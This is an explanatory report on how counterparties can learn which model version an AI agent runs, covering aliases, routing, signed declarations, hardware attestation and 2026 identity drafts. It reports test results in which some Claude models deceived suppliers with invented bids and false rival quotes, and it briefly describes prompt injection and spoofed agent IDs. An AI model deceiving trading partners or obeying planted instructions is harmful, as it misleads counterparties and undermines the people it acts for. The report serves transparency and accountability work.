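# Disclosing and Attesting Which Model Version an AI Agent Runs

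## What a counterparty can and cannot see of an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, for a person or an organisation. The person, online service or other agent on the receiving end of those actions is the agent's counterparty. Usually one company, the agent operator, builds and runs the agent, and another, the model provider, runs the model and answers the operator's requests. One company can do both, as OpenAI does for the agents in ChatGPT. The counterparty deals with the finished agent and rarely learns which model writes its messages or when a different model takes over. An operator can disclose this by publishing a statement of what the agent runs. With attestation, hardware or a named third party issues a signed report of the software that is running, so the counterparty need not rely on the operator's word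 alone.

Agents already deal with strangers in large numbers. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots, assistants that browse the web, send email and make purchases, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots had previously required a $100 plan (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, "books, buys and negotiates" for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Some services object to such agents. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

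Many counterparties do not know that they are dealing with an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI, and that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A counterparty could therefore guess the family with fair odds, but that would not identify the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists seven general-purpose GPT-6 models released between 3 September and 17 November 2026.

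The proposal that agents should carry information about themselves dates from January 2024, when *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) set out three measures. Agent identifiers would tell the other parties to an interaction whether an agent is involved and which one. Real-time monitoring would let the company running an agent, or the services the agent uses, flag and stop bad behaviour. Activity logs would keep a record for later investigation, including changes to the agent such as an update to its weights. Chan and colleagues expected that services might refuse requests whose identifiers lacked certain guarantees, and that proving an agent's origin might require cryptographic methods from software attestation. They did not call for immediate adoption, and argued that where agents stand in for people, information about the agents might amount to information about their users.

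### A seller's model changes overnight

In a hypothetical example, a café chain uses an AI agent to buy coffee beans every Monday from a wholesaler's agent, and the two negotiate price, quantity and delivery date. Over ten weeks, the seller's agent has opened about 15% above the final price and made a concession by the third message, and every delivery it promised has arrived. The café chain has adjusted its own agent's instructions to suit this behavior. Before the next order, a different model replaces the one running the seller's agent. On Monday, the buyer's agent finds the same address, agent name and greeting, but it is now negotiating with a model whose habits nobody at the café chain has observed.

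The buyer sees the text of the messages, how long each one took, and eventually the beans and an invoice. Its agent could ask the seller's agent which model it runs, but the reply is weak evidence because the seller's operator can tell the model what to answer. Everything else about the seller's agent is on machines the buyer cannot inspect.

### The layers behind the seller's agent

The bottom layer is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to a given text. One fixed set of weights is a model version. Several other layers also shape what the seller's agent writes on Monday, and different companies control them.

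| Layer | Its part in the seller's agent | Who controls it | What reaches the buyer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model version) | Produce each reply | The provider; the operator chooses from the versions on offer, or runs a downloadable model itself | Only what the operator chooses to declare |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Set how much chance enters the wording, and how long the model works before it answers | The operator, within the provider's limits and defaults | At most a change of speed |
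| System prompt | Gives standing instructions, such as the lowest price to accept | The operator | Its effects on tone and terms |
| Scaffold | Runs the model in a loop and stores notes on past weeks | The operator, or the provider if it supplies a ready-made scaffold | Nothing directly |
| Tools | Look up stock, issue invoices, book deliveries | The operator and the services behind the tools | The results |
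| Routing | Sends each task to one of several models | The operator or the provider | Nothing directly |

Real agents have all of these layers and sometimes more. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes Muse, an agent that runs on a model named Muse Spark inside a private virtual machine. A second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval. A shop that negotiates with Muse is therefore dealing with the output of at least two agents.

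Routing makes it hardest to state which model version an agent runs, because there may be more than one. When OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026, they ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Forlini reported that in November OpenAI began routing different tasks to models that need less computing power, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. A merchant who sold to the same customer's Dot in October and again in late November may therefore have dealt with two models. Even within one November purchase, one model may have compared prices and another written the email. Operators can also set up switching themselves. Claude Fable 5 sometimes declines requests on safety grounds, and Anthropic offers operators a way to retry those requests on another Claude model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

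Changes to the upper layers can also alter an agent considerably while the weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March to cut waiting times, and had shipped a faulty change to how the agent stored its earlier work on 26 March. The fault made the model seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026), *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which reduced coding quality. Because the models themselves did not cause the problems, a counterparty could not have detected them from a statement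 of the model version, even though that statement would have been accurate throughout.

The same episode suggests how hard such changes are to notice from outside. Anthropic controls every layer of Claude Code, yet it found the early complaints difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The café chain has much less evidence to work with, because it sees only one negotiation a week.

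### Names that stay fixed and names that move

An operator picks a model by naming it in each request to the provider. A snapshot name always leads to the same version, while an alias can be pointed to a new version by the provider at any time. In January 2026, OpenAI pointed its alias `gpt-realtime-mini` to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025 and told operators who wanted the earlier model to request `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT, received five new snapshots between 28 May and 24 November 2026.

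A model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same format but is itself a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation and now releases any change of weights under a new name. Google makes a weaker commitment. Its stable models "usually don't change", and its "latest" aliases move with every new release, with two weeks' notice by email only for breaking changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that snapshots let operators lock in a version, but it lists only one undated name, `gpt-6-astra`. A buyer who received any of these names from a seller would need the provider's documentation to know whether it refers to a fixed version.

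This is how the wholesaler's agent could change without anyone at the wholesaler, or at the software firm that operates its agent, having done anything. Suppose the firm wrote `chat-latest` into its settings in the summer. On 7 October OpenAI moved the alias, and from then on the same request brought answers from a different model. The firm would know if it read the provider's changelog. If it did not, the update was silent for the operator as well as for the buyer. (A careful firm would have avoided this, since OpenAI recommends other models for agents in commercial use.)

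Pinning a snapshot closes that route but not others. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its name and weights stay the same, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. Providers also fix models without renaming them. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, and advised operators who rely on images to rerun their evaluations. Since that month, OpenAI has also offered a ready-made scaffold through its Agents API, and on 30 October it changed how the scaffold shortens long conversations by default. For operators who use it, OpenAI can therefore change the scaffold as well as the model.

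A counterparty that times an agent's replies may also wrongly conclude that the model has changed. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the model or its weights.

### Who sent the agent, what it may do, and what is running

Discussions of "agent identity" tend to conflate three questions the café chain might have. The first is whether the agent really acts for the wholesaler. The second is what the agent may do, for instance whether it can grant a 12% discount or commit the wholesaler to a delivery date. The third is what is running, meaning the model version and the layers around it. The Wednesday night replacement changed only the answer to the third question, which is the subject here.

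Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) keep the three questions apart in their proposal for an "agent profile", a record in a third-party registry that counterparties could query. The profile has one entry for the principal (the legal person the agent acts for), one for the scope of the agent's authorisation, and an "agent bill of materials" that includes the underlying models. The separation matters because the answer to one question is poor evidence about the others. After a meeting of the internet's main standards body, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software makes a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. A fraudster, for example, can run the same model as the wholesaler. Equally, a counterparty that has confirmed that an agent belongs to the wholesaler and is authorised still does not know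 which model it runs.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI is not enough either. The EU's AI Act requires this notice, but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who receive it may still not know which AI system they are talking to, or that the system is easier than most to attack. The paper proposes giving each instance, roughly one chat session, an identifier with information about the wider system attached. The café chain's Monday negotiation is only one of many sessions on the same version, and these sessions can behave differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them.

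### Declared, signed and attested

Suppose the wholesaler's operator decides to tell the buyer what its agent runs. It can do so at three strengths.

The weakest evidence is a declaration. The operator writes the name of the model version in a file or a message header, and the buyer must decide whether to believe it. Anyone can write such a line. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) notes that an attacker can copy a system's name into their own requests.

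A signed declaration carries a digital signature, a value that shows who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The café chain can therefore confirm that the statement came from the operator and hold the operator to it in a dispute, but it can't tell from the signature whether the statement is true. An operator could sign a declaration naming last month's version in good faith because it didn't notice that an alias had moved, or it could knowingly name the wrong version.

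Attestation is meant to close that gap, and its hardware form combines a hash with a secure enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, so a hash of the weights identifies a version much more precisely than a name does. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that isolates running code from the machine's owner, and the processor can sign a report of the code loaded there. If the seller's model ran in such an enclave and the report covered the weights, the buyer's agent could compare the hash in this Monday's report with last Monday's. If the hashes differed, the buyer's agent would know before the first offer that the model had been replaced. The buyer would still need assurance that the report came from the machine answering its messages, and a report on the weights alone would not show a change to the system prompt. If a named third party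 does the attesting instead, such as an auditor with access to the operator's servers, the buyer's trust depends on that auditor and on how recently the auditor checked.

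## What a counterparty gains from knowing the version

Knowing that the seller's model changed on Wednesday night is useful to the café chain only if the new model treats buyers differently from the old one and the chain can act on the news on Monday. There is fairly good experimental evidence that models differ in how they treat buyers. Whether the news would change a decision depends on the deal, and a small calculation shows how.

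### How far behaviour moves between versions

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games from experimental economics, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games test cooperation. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Most games ran for ten rounds. The prompt gave the number of rounds and both players' previous moves, and it labeled the options with neutral letters so that models couldn't choose one because its name sounded nicer.

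Across the ten cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. The figures are not quite comparable, because the small models also played against one another, while the large ones played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Comparisons within one company's range avoid this problem and are also closer to a silent update.

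| Range | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI, large | GPT-5.3, 23.0% | GPT-5.4, 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, 56.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 69.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 70.9% |

Affonso's headline result for OpenAI is a fall in cooperation from 50.3% to 1.5%, but it compares a Mini model with a Nano one, so part of the fall may be due to size. Affonso also writes that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would meet a model that defects 33 times as often. The paper's own numbers don't support this, though they do show a change that is bad for the counterparty. Cooperation falls to about an eighth of its former level, and defection rises from roughly half of all choices to 94%.

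Other kinds of behaviour varied little between models. All 25 scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination and between 0.28 and 0.38 on competitiveness. When models bargained with each other over a sum, the share they demanded was unrelated to how cooperative they were elsewhere. A café chain that learned it was facing a less cooperative model would therefore have no reason to expect harder haggling over the price, but it would have some reason to worry that the seller might break an understanding when it stood to gain.

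That worry is greatest in the last round, because the other player can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 always cooperated in the first round, and did so in 56% and 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Averages can hide such differences between neighbouring versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 have almost the same overall cooperation rate, but Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of final rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 59%.

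It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to the coffee trade. The games are abstract, and Affonso gave the models no system prompt, whereas the wholesaler's operator will have told its agent what to protect and whom to please. All the models predate GPT-6, and the longest series cover small, cheap ones. Affonso ran the larger models only once for each game and opponent, which leaves a margin of error of up to about ten points either way. The changes from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro are still too large for that error to explain.

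A second study found more continuity. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment with newer models. Each model wrote 75 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, split equally between aggressive, cooperative and neutral, and then turned them into programs. Populations of twelve players used these strategies, and the types that scored better spread until one had taken over. When the three types started in equal numbers, aggressive players took over in 2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiment. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 14% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does.

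The two Claude models were "virtually indistinguishable" in the even-start runs, but they differed when eight of the twelve players began as aggressive. The aggressive type then won 36% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12% with Sonnet 4.6. Instructions also changed the results within a single version: asking Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its own strategies raised the aggressive share from 2% to 23% in the even-start runs.

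This work gives a counterparty no rule for predicting how the next update will change a model's behaviour. GPT-5 Mini was less cooperative than its predecessor in one study, and GPT-5.4 Mini was less aggressive than its predecessor in the other. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, also found that groups of agents fare substantially better with some models than with others, and Zúñiga Bolívar interprets their work as showing that newer models produce worse outcomes.

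Simulated businesses are closer to the café chain's situation. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used deception, but that the company could find no instance of it in Opus 4.8. Deception returned in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds in the same test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which adds that a simulation does not prove the model would do this in a live business. If it did, a supplier whose customer upgraded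 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 that summer would have started receiving false claims about rival quotes.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose that a deal earns the café chain 10 if the seller honours it and costs 20 if the seller does not, and that the old version of the seller's agent honours 90% of deals and the new one 40%. An average deal is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 with the old version and 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 with the new one. Suppose also that the café chain thinks there is a 30% chance that the new version is running.

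| What the café chain does | If the old version is running (70%) | If the new version is running (30%) | Average per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders without knowing | 7 | −8 | 2.5 |
| Finds out, and orders only from the old version | 7 | 0 | 4.9 |

Learning the version is worth the difference, 2.4 per deal. Economists call this the value of information, and it is the most the café chain should pay to find out. The whole gain comes from the 30% of deals that the chain would then turn down, each with an expected loss of 8.

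The value of knowing the version depends on how unsure the café chain was to begin with. If p is the chance that the new version is running, ordering without knowing the version is worth 7 − 15p, which falls to zero when p is 7/15, or about 47%. Up to that point, knowing the version is worth 8p. Beyond it, a chain that didn't know the version would stop ordering, so knowing is worth 7(1 − p), from the good deals it would have missed. The value peaks at about 3.7 when p is 7/15, where ordering and not ordering look equally good, and is zero when the chain is already certain which version is running.

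Knowing the version also has no value when the café chain would do the same thing whichever version it faced. At these stakes, ordering pays if the seller honours more than two thirds of its deals. If the new version honoured 70% instead of 40%, the café chain would order from both versions and gain nothing by telling them apart. A buyer whose contract obliges it to order every week would also gain nothing.

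Ordinary commercial protection can also reduce the value of knowing the version. Suppose a payment service charges 3 to hold the café chain's money until the beans arrive, so that a broken deal no longer costs 20. Using the service on every order is worth 4.5 a deal. A buyer who knew the version would use the service only with the new version and would average 5.2, so the information now adds just 0.7. For small purchases, a refund guarantee may well be better value than a verified model version.

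The value of knowing a counterparty's version also depends on which side has something to give away. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games in which one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as it could, while another tried to raise money from it. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, while which agent did the asking explained 2%. (Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.) On this evidence, a shop's refund agent would learn little from the version of the agent asking for a refund, but the customer's outcome would depend heavily on the version that decides. Retraining can drastically change how much an agent gives away. After training on persuasive dialogues, a small model that had given away 12% of its money gave away 84% under the same instructions.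 In this game, however, a pledge counts as paid as soon as the agent makes it, so the results do not address the café chain's problem of whether an agent keeps a promise later.

A counterparty may also care how competent the other agent is, apart from its honesty. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the models' capability tier determined how much of the possible joint gain they realised and how reliably they avoided contracts that left them worse off. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases, but took about three rounds where fully rational bargainers would have needed little more than one. Once the study accounted for the delay, only 66% of the possible gain was left.

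The café chain's figure of 2.4 assumes that the seller's declaration is accurate. If the declaration names the old version in a quarter of the deals where the new one is running, perhaps because nobody noticed that an alias had moved, the information is worth 1.8 a deal. If it always names the old version, it is worth nothing. The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the 90% and 40% figures, and that the seller's agent doesn't change its behavior once it learns whom it is dealing with. On the day a version comes out, nobody has a delivery record for it, so the café chain can learn from the name only that its own records are about a different model.

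### Retesting, known faults and blame

Even with that much information, a counterparty knows when to start checking again. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a provider releases a new model version, an organisation running an agent should suspend it, discard the baseline its monitoring software uses to recognise normal behaviour, and restore the agent only after new tests. The café chain can't suspend the wholesaler's agent, but it can place a small order first or have an employee read each offer for a few weeks. If it knows the new model's name and the model is commercially available, it can also pay for access and rehearse Monday's negotiation, though a hostile buyer could use the same access to look for weaknesses.

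A counterparty that retests an agent only when the model's version name changes can miss a change in behavior. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o judged the work of agents that adapt to their judge. The researchers ran it eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the same dated snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. In May the agents' preferences clearly followed the judge's, but in June the effect was exactly zero in every run. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. That claim is too strong, because the routing or sampling around the model could also have caused the change, and this is a single case.

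Knowing the version also lets a counterparty look up faults that others have found. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it reported that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or message makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic added that its safeguards close the gap in practice. A bank that receives a payment order from an agent on Opus 4.8 could ask the account holder to confirm the order unless it knows that those safeguards are on. Opus 4.8 is also the version in which Andon Labs found no deception, so the upgrade made an agent less likely to lie to its trading partners but, without the safeguards, easier for a third party to hijack. Which version is better for a counterparty therefore depends on which risk concerns it more.

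In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's identifier could also link to past incidents at several levels of detail, for example all those involving hospitals and the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024. A hospital could check this list before letting an outside agent book appointments. The list's usefulness would depend on how well it was maintained, and the paper notes that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the safety document it published for the first version.

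The third use is in investigating after something has gone wrong. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates several further agents, possibly with different companies, and has each one make scam phone calls. The telephone service stores every caller's identifier with the record of the call, so the police can follow the links from the calling agents back to the agent that created them, and from there to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could often do the same by tracing internet addresses, only more slowly. The investigation in this scenario also depends mostly on the identity of the particular agent, and knowing the model version adds little.

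The version helps more when the fault lies in the model itself. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number can be used to find the maintenance history of one Boeing 747, while the type designation lets every airline with a 747 know that a defect may affect its planes too. Suppose that in one week forty wholesalers' agents began promising stock they did not have. Without version records, customers would suspect the wholesalers of carelessness. A log showing that all forty agents had moved to the same new model two days earlier would suggest that the model was at fault, and other wholesalers on that version would know to check their own agents' promises. The log could also help settle whether the wholesaler or the software firm that allowed the change should pay.

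### Watching behaviour instead

A sceptical buyer could object that it can observe the agent's conduct directly, without knowing the version. The café chain wants its beans to arrive, and it can count deliveries. The version is only a proxy for conduct, and a rewritten system prompt can change conduct without changing the version. Counting also works quickly with the numbers used above. If the first delivery after the suspected change fails, the probability that the new version is running rises from 30% to 72%, well past the 47% at which the café chain should stop ordering.

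But by then the café chain has lost 20, which a disclosure before the order would have prevented. A buyer with fifty small orders a year may accept that loss to learn how the agent behaves, but a buyer making one large purchase can't. Counting also fails against an agent that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games, where nine rounds of mostly good conduct were no guide to what it would do in the tenth.

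Some losses go unnoticed. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Four versions of the market ran in parallel, and in two of them each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

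The people on the losing side did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus, on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This was a friendly market among colleagues, and the difference between the small model and the large one was bigger than in most updates. Still, participants saw the results of all four markets side by side before answering, which is far more than a buyer normally sees.

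Reputation can solve only part of the problem, because ratings pool buyers' experience under the agent's name, which stays the same when the model changes. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's conduct changes when its operator replaces only the model. They gave three open-weight models the same persona, rules and memory, including three past occasions when the agent had refused to cut corners. They then pressed each model to break the rules in 12 regulated fields, over 5,760 runs. Some swaps changed how often the agent complied with the rules, and others made no measurable difference. Asking the models beforehand did not reveal these differences, because all three answered that they would comply fully.

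Those swaps were between different companies' models, and an update within one company's range may well change less, as the steady results for Anthropic's larger models suggest. Ten weeks of good deliveries are therefore still evidence of reliability after Wednesday night, but weaker evidence than before, and the café chain can only give them less weight if it knows that the model changed and when. The change affects the wholesaler's own reputation less. The wholesaler still owes the beans whichever model it used to make the deal, and if it expects to answer for a broken promise, it has a reason to test the new model before its customers do.

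## Choosing what to declare

An operator that discloses what its agent runs must choose which facts to declare. If the wholesaler's operator declares only a model name, the café chain won't learn of edits to the system prompt, but publishing the whole prompt would reveal the lowest price the agent may accept. Researchers and engineers have proposed several sets of fields between these extremes, and each leaves some changes to the agent undisclosed.

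### An identifier and its attributes

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues divide an ID into an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one instance, so the café chain's negotiations on 5 October and 12 October would have different identifiers. The attributes are any facts that could matter to somebody dealing with that instance. They can describe its behaviour (e.g. past incidents), properties (e.g. test results), context (e.g. the system prompt or stored memory) or relationships (e.g. the agent that created it).

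For a basic version, the paper suggests identifiers of the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The system identifier is the same for every session on one system and should change when the underlying model changes. For example, ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning (further training on extra data) also calls for a new system identifier, linked to the old one. If the café chain received `beans-41:1005` one Monday and `beans-42:1012` the next, it would know that the model had changed, even if it had never heard of either model. The rule covers only the model and its fine-tuning, so an edited prompt or a new tool would appear among the attributes, if at all.

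Chan and colleagues tentatively recommend that companies start with three attributes: the system's safety document, a database of its incidents, and the IDs of the instances that created it or that it created. These attributes do not include a field for the model version. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) sets a smaller minimum of a unique identifier for the instance, and makes a safety document or certifications optional.

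*VET Your Agent* (2025) instead makes the ID a hash of a document that describes the agent's core model and tools, so an operator can't change a declared component and keep the old ID. But a minor tool update also changes the ID, which cuts the agent off from its ten weeks of good deliveries unless somebody links the new ID to the old one.

Not everyone needs to see every attribute. Chan and colleagues distinguish the parties that receive an ID because they deal with the agent from those, such as auditors and regulators, that obtain it some other way. The name of the agent's user might be suitable only for a government authority. Deciding who should see the system prompt is harder, because it can contain both private information about the user and something the counterparty needs to know, such as a planted instruction to ignore the model's rules. The wholesaler's operator could give its buyers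 the model name and let only an auditor read the prompt. It could not easily stop recipients from sharing an attribute, so it should assume that other buyers may learn anything it discloses to one of them.

### Verifiable and accurate

According to Chan and colleagues, the café chain can trust an ID only if four conditions hold. The ID it received must be the one the author created, the stated author must be the real one, the ID must belong to the agent the chain is dealing with, and the chain must trust the author.

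Three attacks correspond to the first three conditions. In tampering, somebody alters the ID on its way to the café chain. Ordinary encrypted connections prevent this. In ID spoofing, a fraudster writes a new ID in the operator's name, which a digital signature would expose. In instance spoofing, the fraudster attaches a copy of a genuine ID to a different agent. The copied ID carries a valid signature, so the operator also has to tie the ID to the particular messages its agent sends.

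An ID system that withstands all three attacks is verifiable in the paper's sense, but its IDs can still be inaccurate. A software firm that didn't notice that the alias had moved on 7 October would sign `beans-41` again on the 12th. That ID would meet the first three conditions but identify the wrong model. The paper suggests regular audits against such mistakes.

The attackers in all three cases are outsiders. An operator that knowingly claims to run a better model than it does violates only the fourth condition, trust in the author, which the paper sets aside. For a counterparty that wants to know the model version, this is the most important gap in the framework.

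It is also unclear who should write the ID. The model provider knows which weights answered, and the operator knows the prompt and tools, so neither can write a complete ID alone. Chan and colleagues mention such chains of companies but mostly leave them to later work.

### Two drafts from 2026

Two individual internet drafts from 2026 define named fields for these ideas. Anyone may submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, and neither draft is a standard.

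*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) adds AI fields to an existing standard format for signed reports about a device or program. Its February 2026 version had an expiry date of 27 August. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds fields to OAuth, the protocol many online services use to issue access tokens, which let software use an account. That draft expires on 5 January 2027, but it builds on McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), which another draft has since replaced. The details of both sets of fields are likely to change.

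| Subject | EAT profile (February 2026) | OAuth profile (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The session | No field of its own | `agent_instance_id`, the only required field |
| Model name | `ai-model-id`, a globally unique name | `agent_model`, with a model name and an optional version |
| Weights | `ai-model-hash`, a hash of the weights and architecture | No field |
| Instructions | `input-policy-digest`, a hash of the rules on permitted input | No field |
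| Tools | `capabilities` and `allowed-apis`, lists of functions and of addresses the agent may call | No field |
| Surrounding software | `ai-sbom-ref`, a reference to a list of software components | `agent_platform`, the name of the platform |
| Several models | A nested entry for each | The primary model only |

The policy hash in the EAT profile covers limits on the circumstances in which an agent may operate, such as geography. It does not cover the system prompt, and Messous and colleagues leave prompts to future work. Their nested entries are more useful to the wholesaler. Each model an agent uses can have its own name and hash, and the company that owns a component can sign its entry. The provider could therefore sign the part about the model, and the operator could sign the part about the agent.

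The OAuth profile requires much less. An operator can comply without naming a model, or can name one and omit the version. The server that issues the access token may also withhold the model field from the service that receives the token. McGuinness justifies this on privacy grounds, because model details show how an agent is built and, over time, how often its operator upgrades it. A counterparty that wants the version should therefore ask for the optional parts explicitly.

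### What the primary model hides

The `agent_model` field names the primary model that the operator has configured for a session. The declaration stays valid even if the agent sends individual operations to other models, for example when the primary model is unavailable. Only a change of the primary model requires a new declaration. Without this rule, an agent that routes tasks to different models would need new evidence at almost every step.

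The disadvantage is that the counterparty can't tell whether the named model wrote the message it received. The draft sets no limit on the share of operations that other models may handle, so the same declaration is equally valid whatever the share. Suppose the seller's primary model honours 90% of deals and its fallback model 40%, as the two versions did in the earlier calculation. If the fallback model handles a fifth of the deals, the average deal is worth 4 to the café chain, compared with 7 if the declared model handled them all. If the fallback model handles almost half, the average falls to zero.

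An example in McGuinness shows how the rule can undermine a security policy. A project tracker lets an agent change records only if its model is version 7 or later, and an assistant running the fictional model atlas 7.3 qualifies. If the assistant's software then hands one step to a smaller model, that model writes to the tracker with permissions meant for version 7 or later. The draft warns that the field doesn't describe each operation. The assistant also starts a sub-agent on another fictional model, scout 2.0. The sub-agent needs its own access token, so the tracker learns which model it runs, and the token gives it read-only access. Whether a counterparty learns of a smaller model therefore depends on how the operator's software divides the work.

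An operator could avoid this by listing every model that may answer, which the nested entries of the EAT profile allow. A buyer could then prepare for the least reliable model on the list. But by default, the whole report is rejected if any entry fails a check, so a buyer that had not approved the fallback model would turn the agent away. The list also doesn't show which model wrote Monday's offer. The operator would need a record for each message to show that. Another internet draft, by Sharif, ties every output to the model version and deployment configuration that produced it. Such records would answer the café chain's question, but they would also show every buyer how the operator routes its work.

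### A name, a hash or both

A name is enough for looking up faults and rehearsing a negotiation if it refers to only one version. A buyer could not determine the version from an alias such as `chat-latest`, because the declaration stays true when the alias starts referring to a different version.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends including a hash of the weights in every agent's ID. A hash works best for downloadable models, because anyone can download the published file, compute its hash and compare it with the declared one. If the café chain received an unfamiliar hash without a name, it would learn only that it had not seen this file before, so an operator that can give both the name and the hash should do so.

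But most operators can't compute the hash, because they access the model through the provider's servers and don't have the weights. For these models, Messous and colleagues instead use the name, which the counterparty checks against a statement from the provider. The hash field stays empty unless the provider fills it.

### The system prompt

Publishing the whole prompt is the most informative choice, but it is often unacceptable. The café chain could read the seller's price floor and its rules for making concessions, then negotiate straight down to the floor. Publishing the prompt is less risky for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

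Many designs therefore use a hash of the prompt. If the operator honestly declares the same hash on two Mondays, the café chain knows that the prompt did not change, but not what instructions it contains. "Never promise stock we do not have" and "promise whatever closes the sale" both hash to random-looking strings. A new hash shows that the prompt changed, but not how much, because correcting a comma alters the hash as thoroughly as reversing an instruction does.

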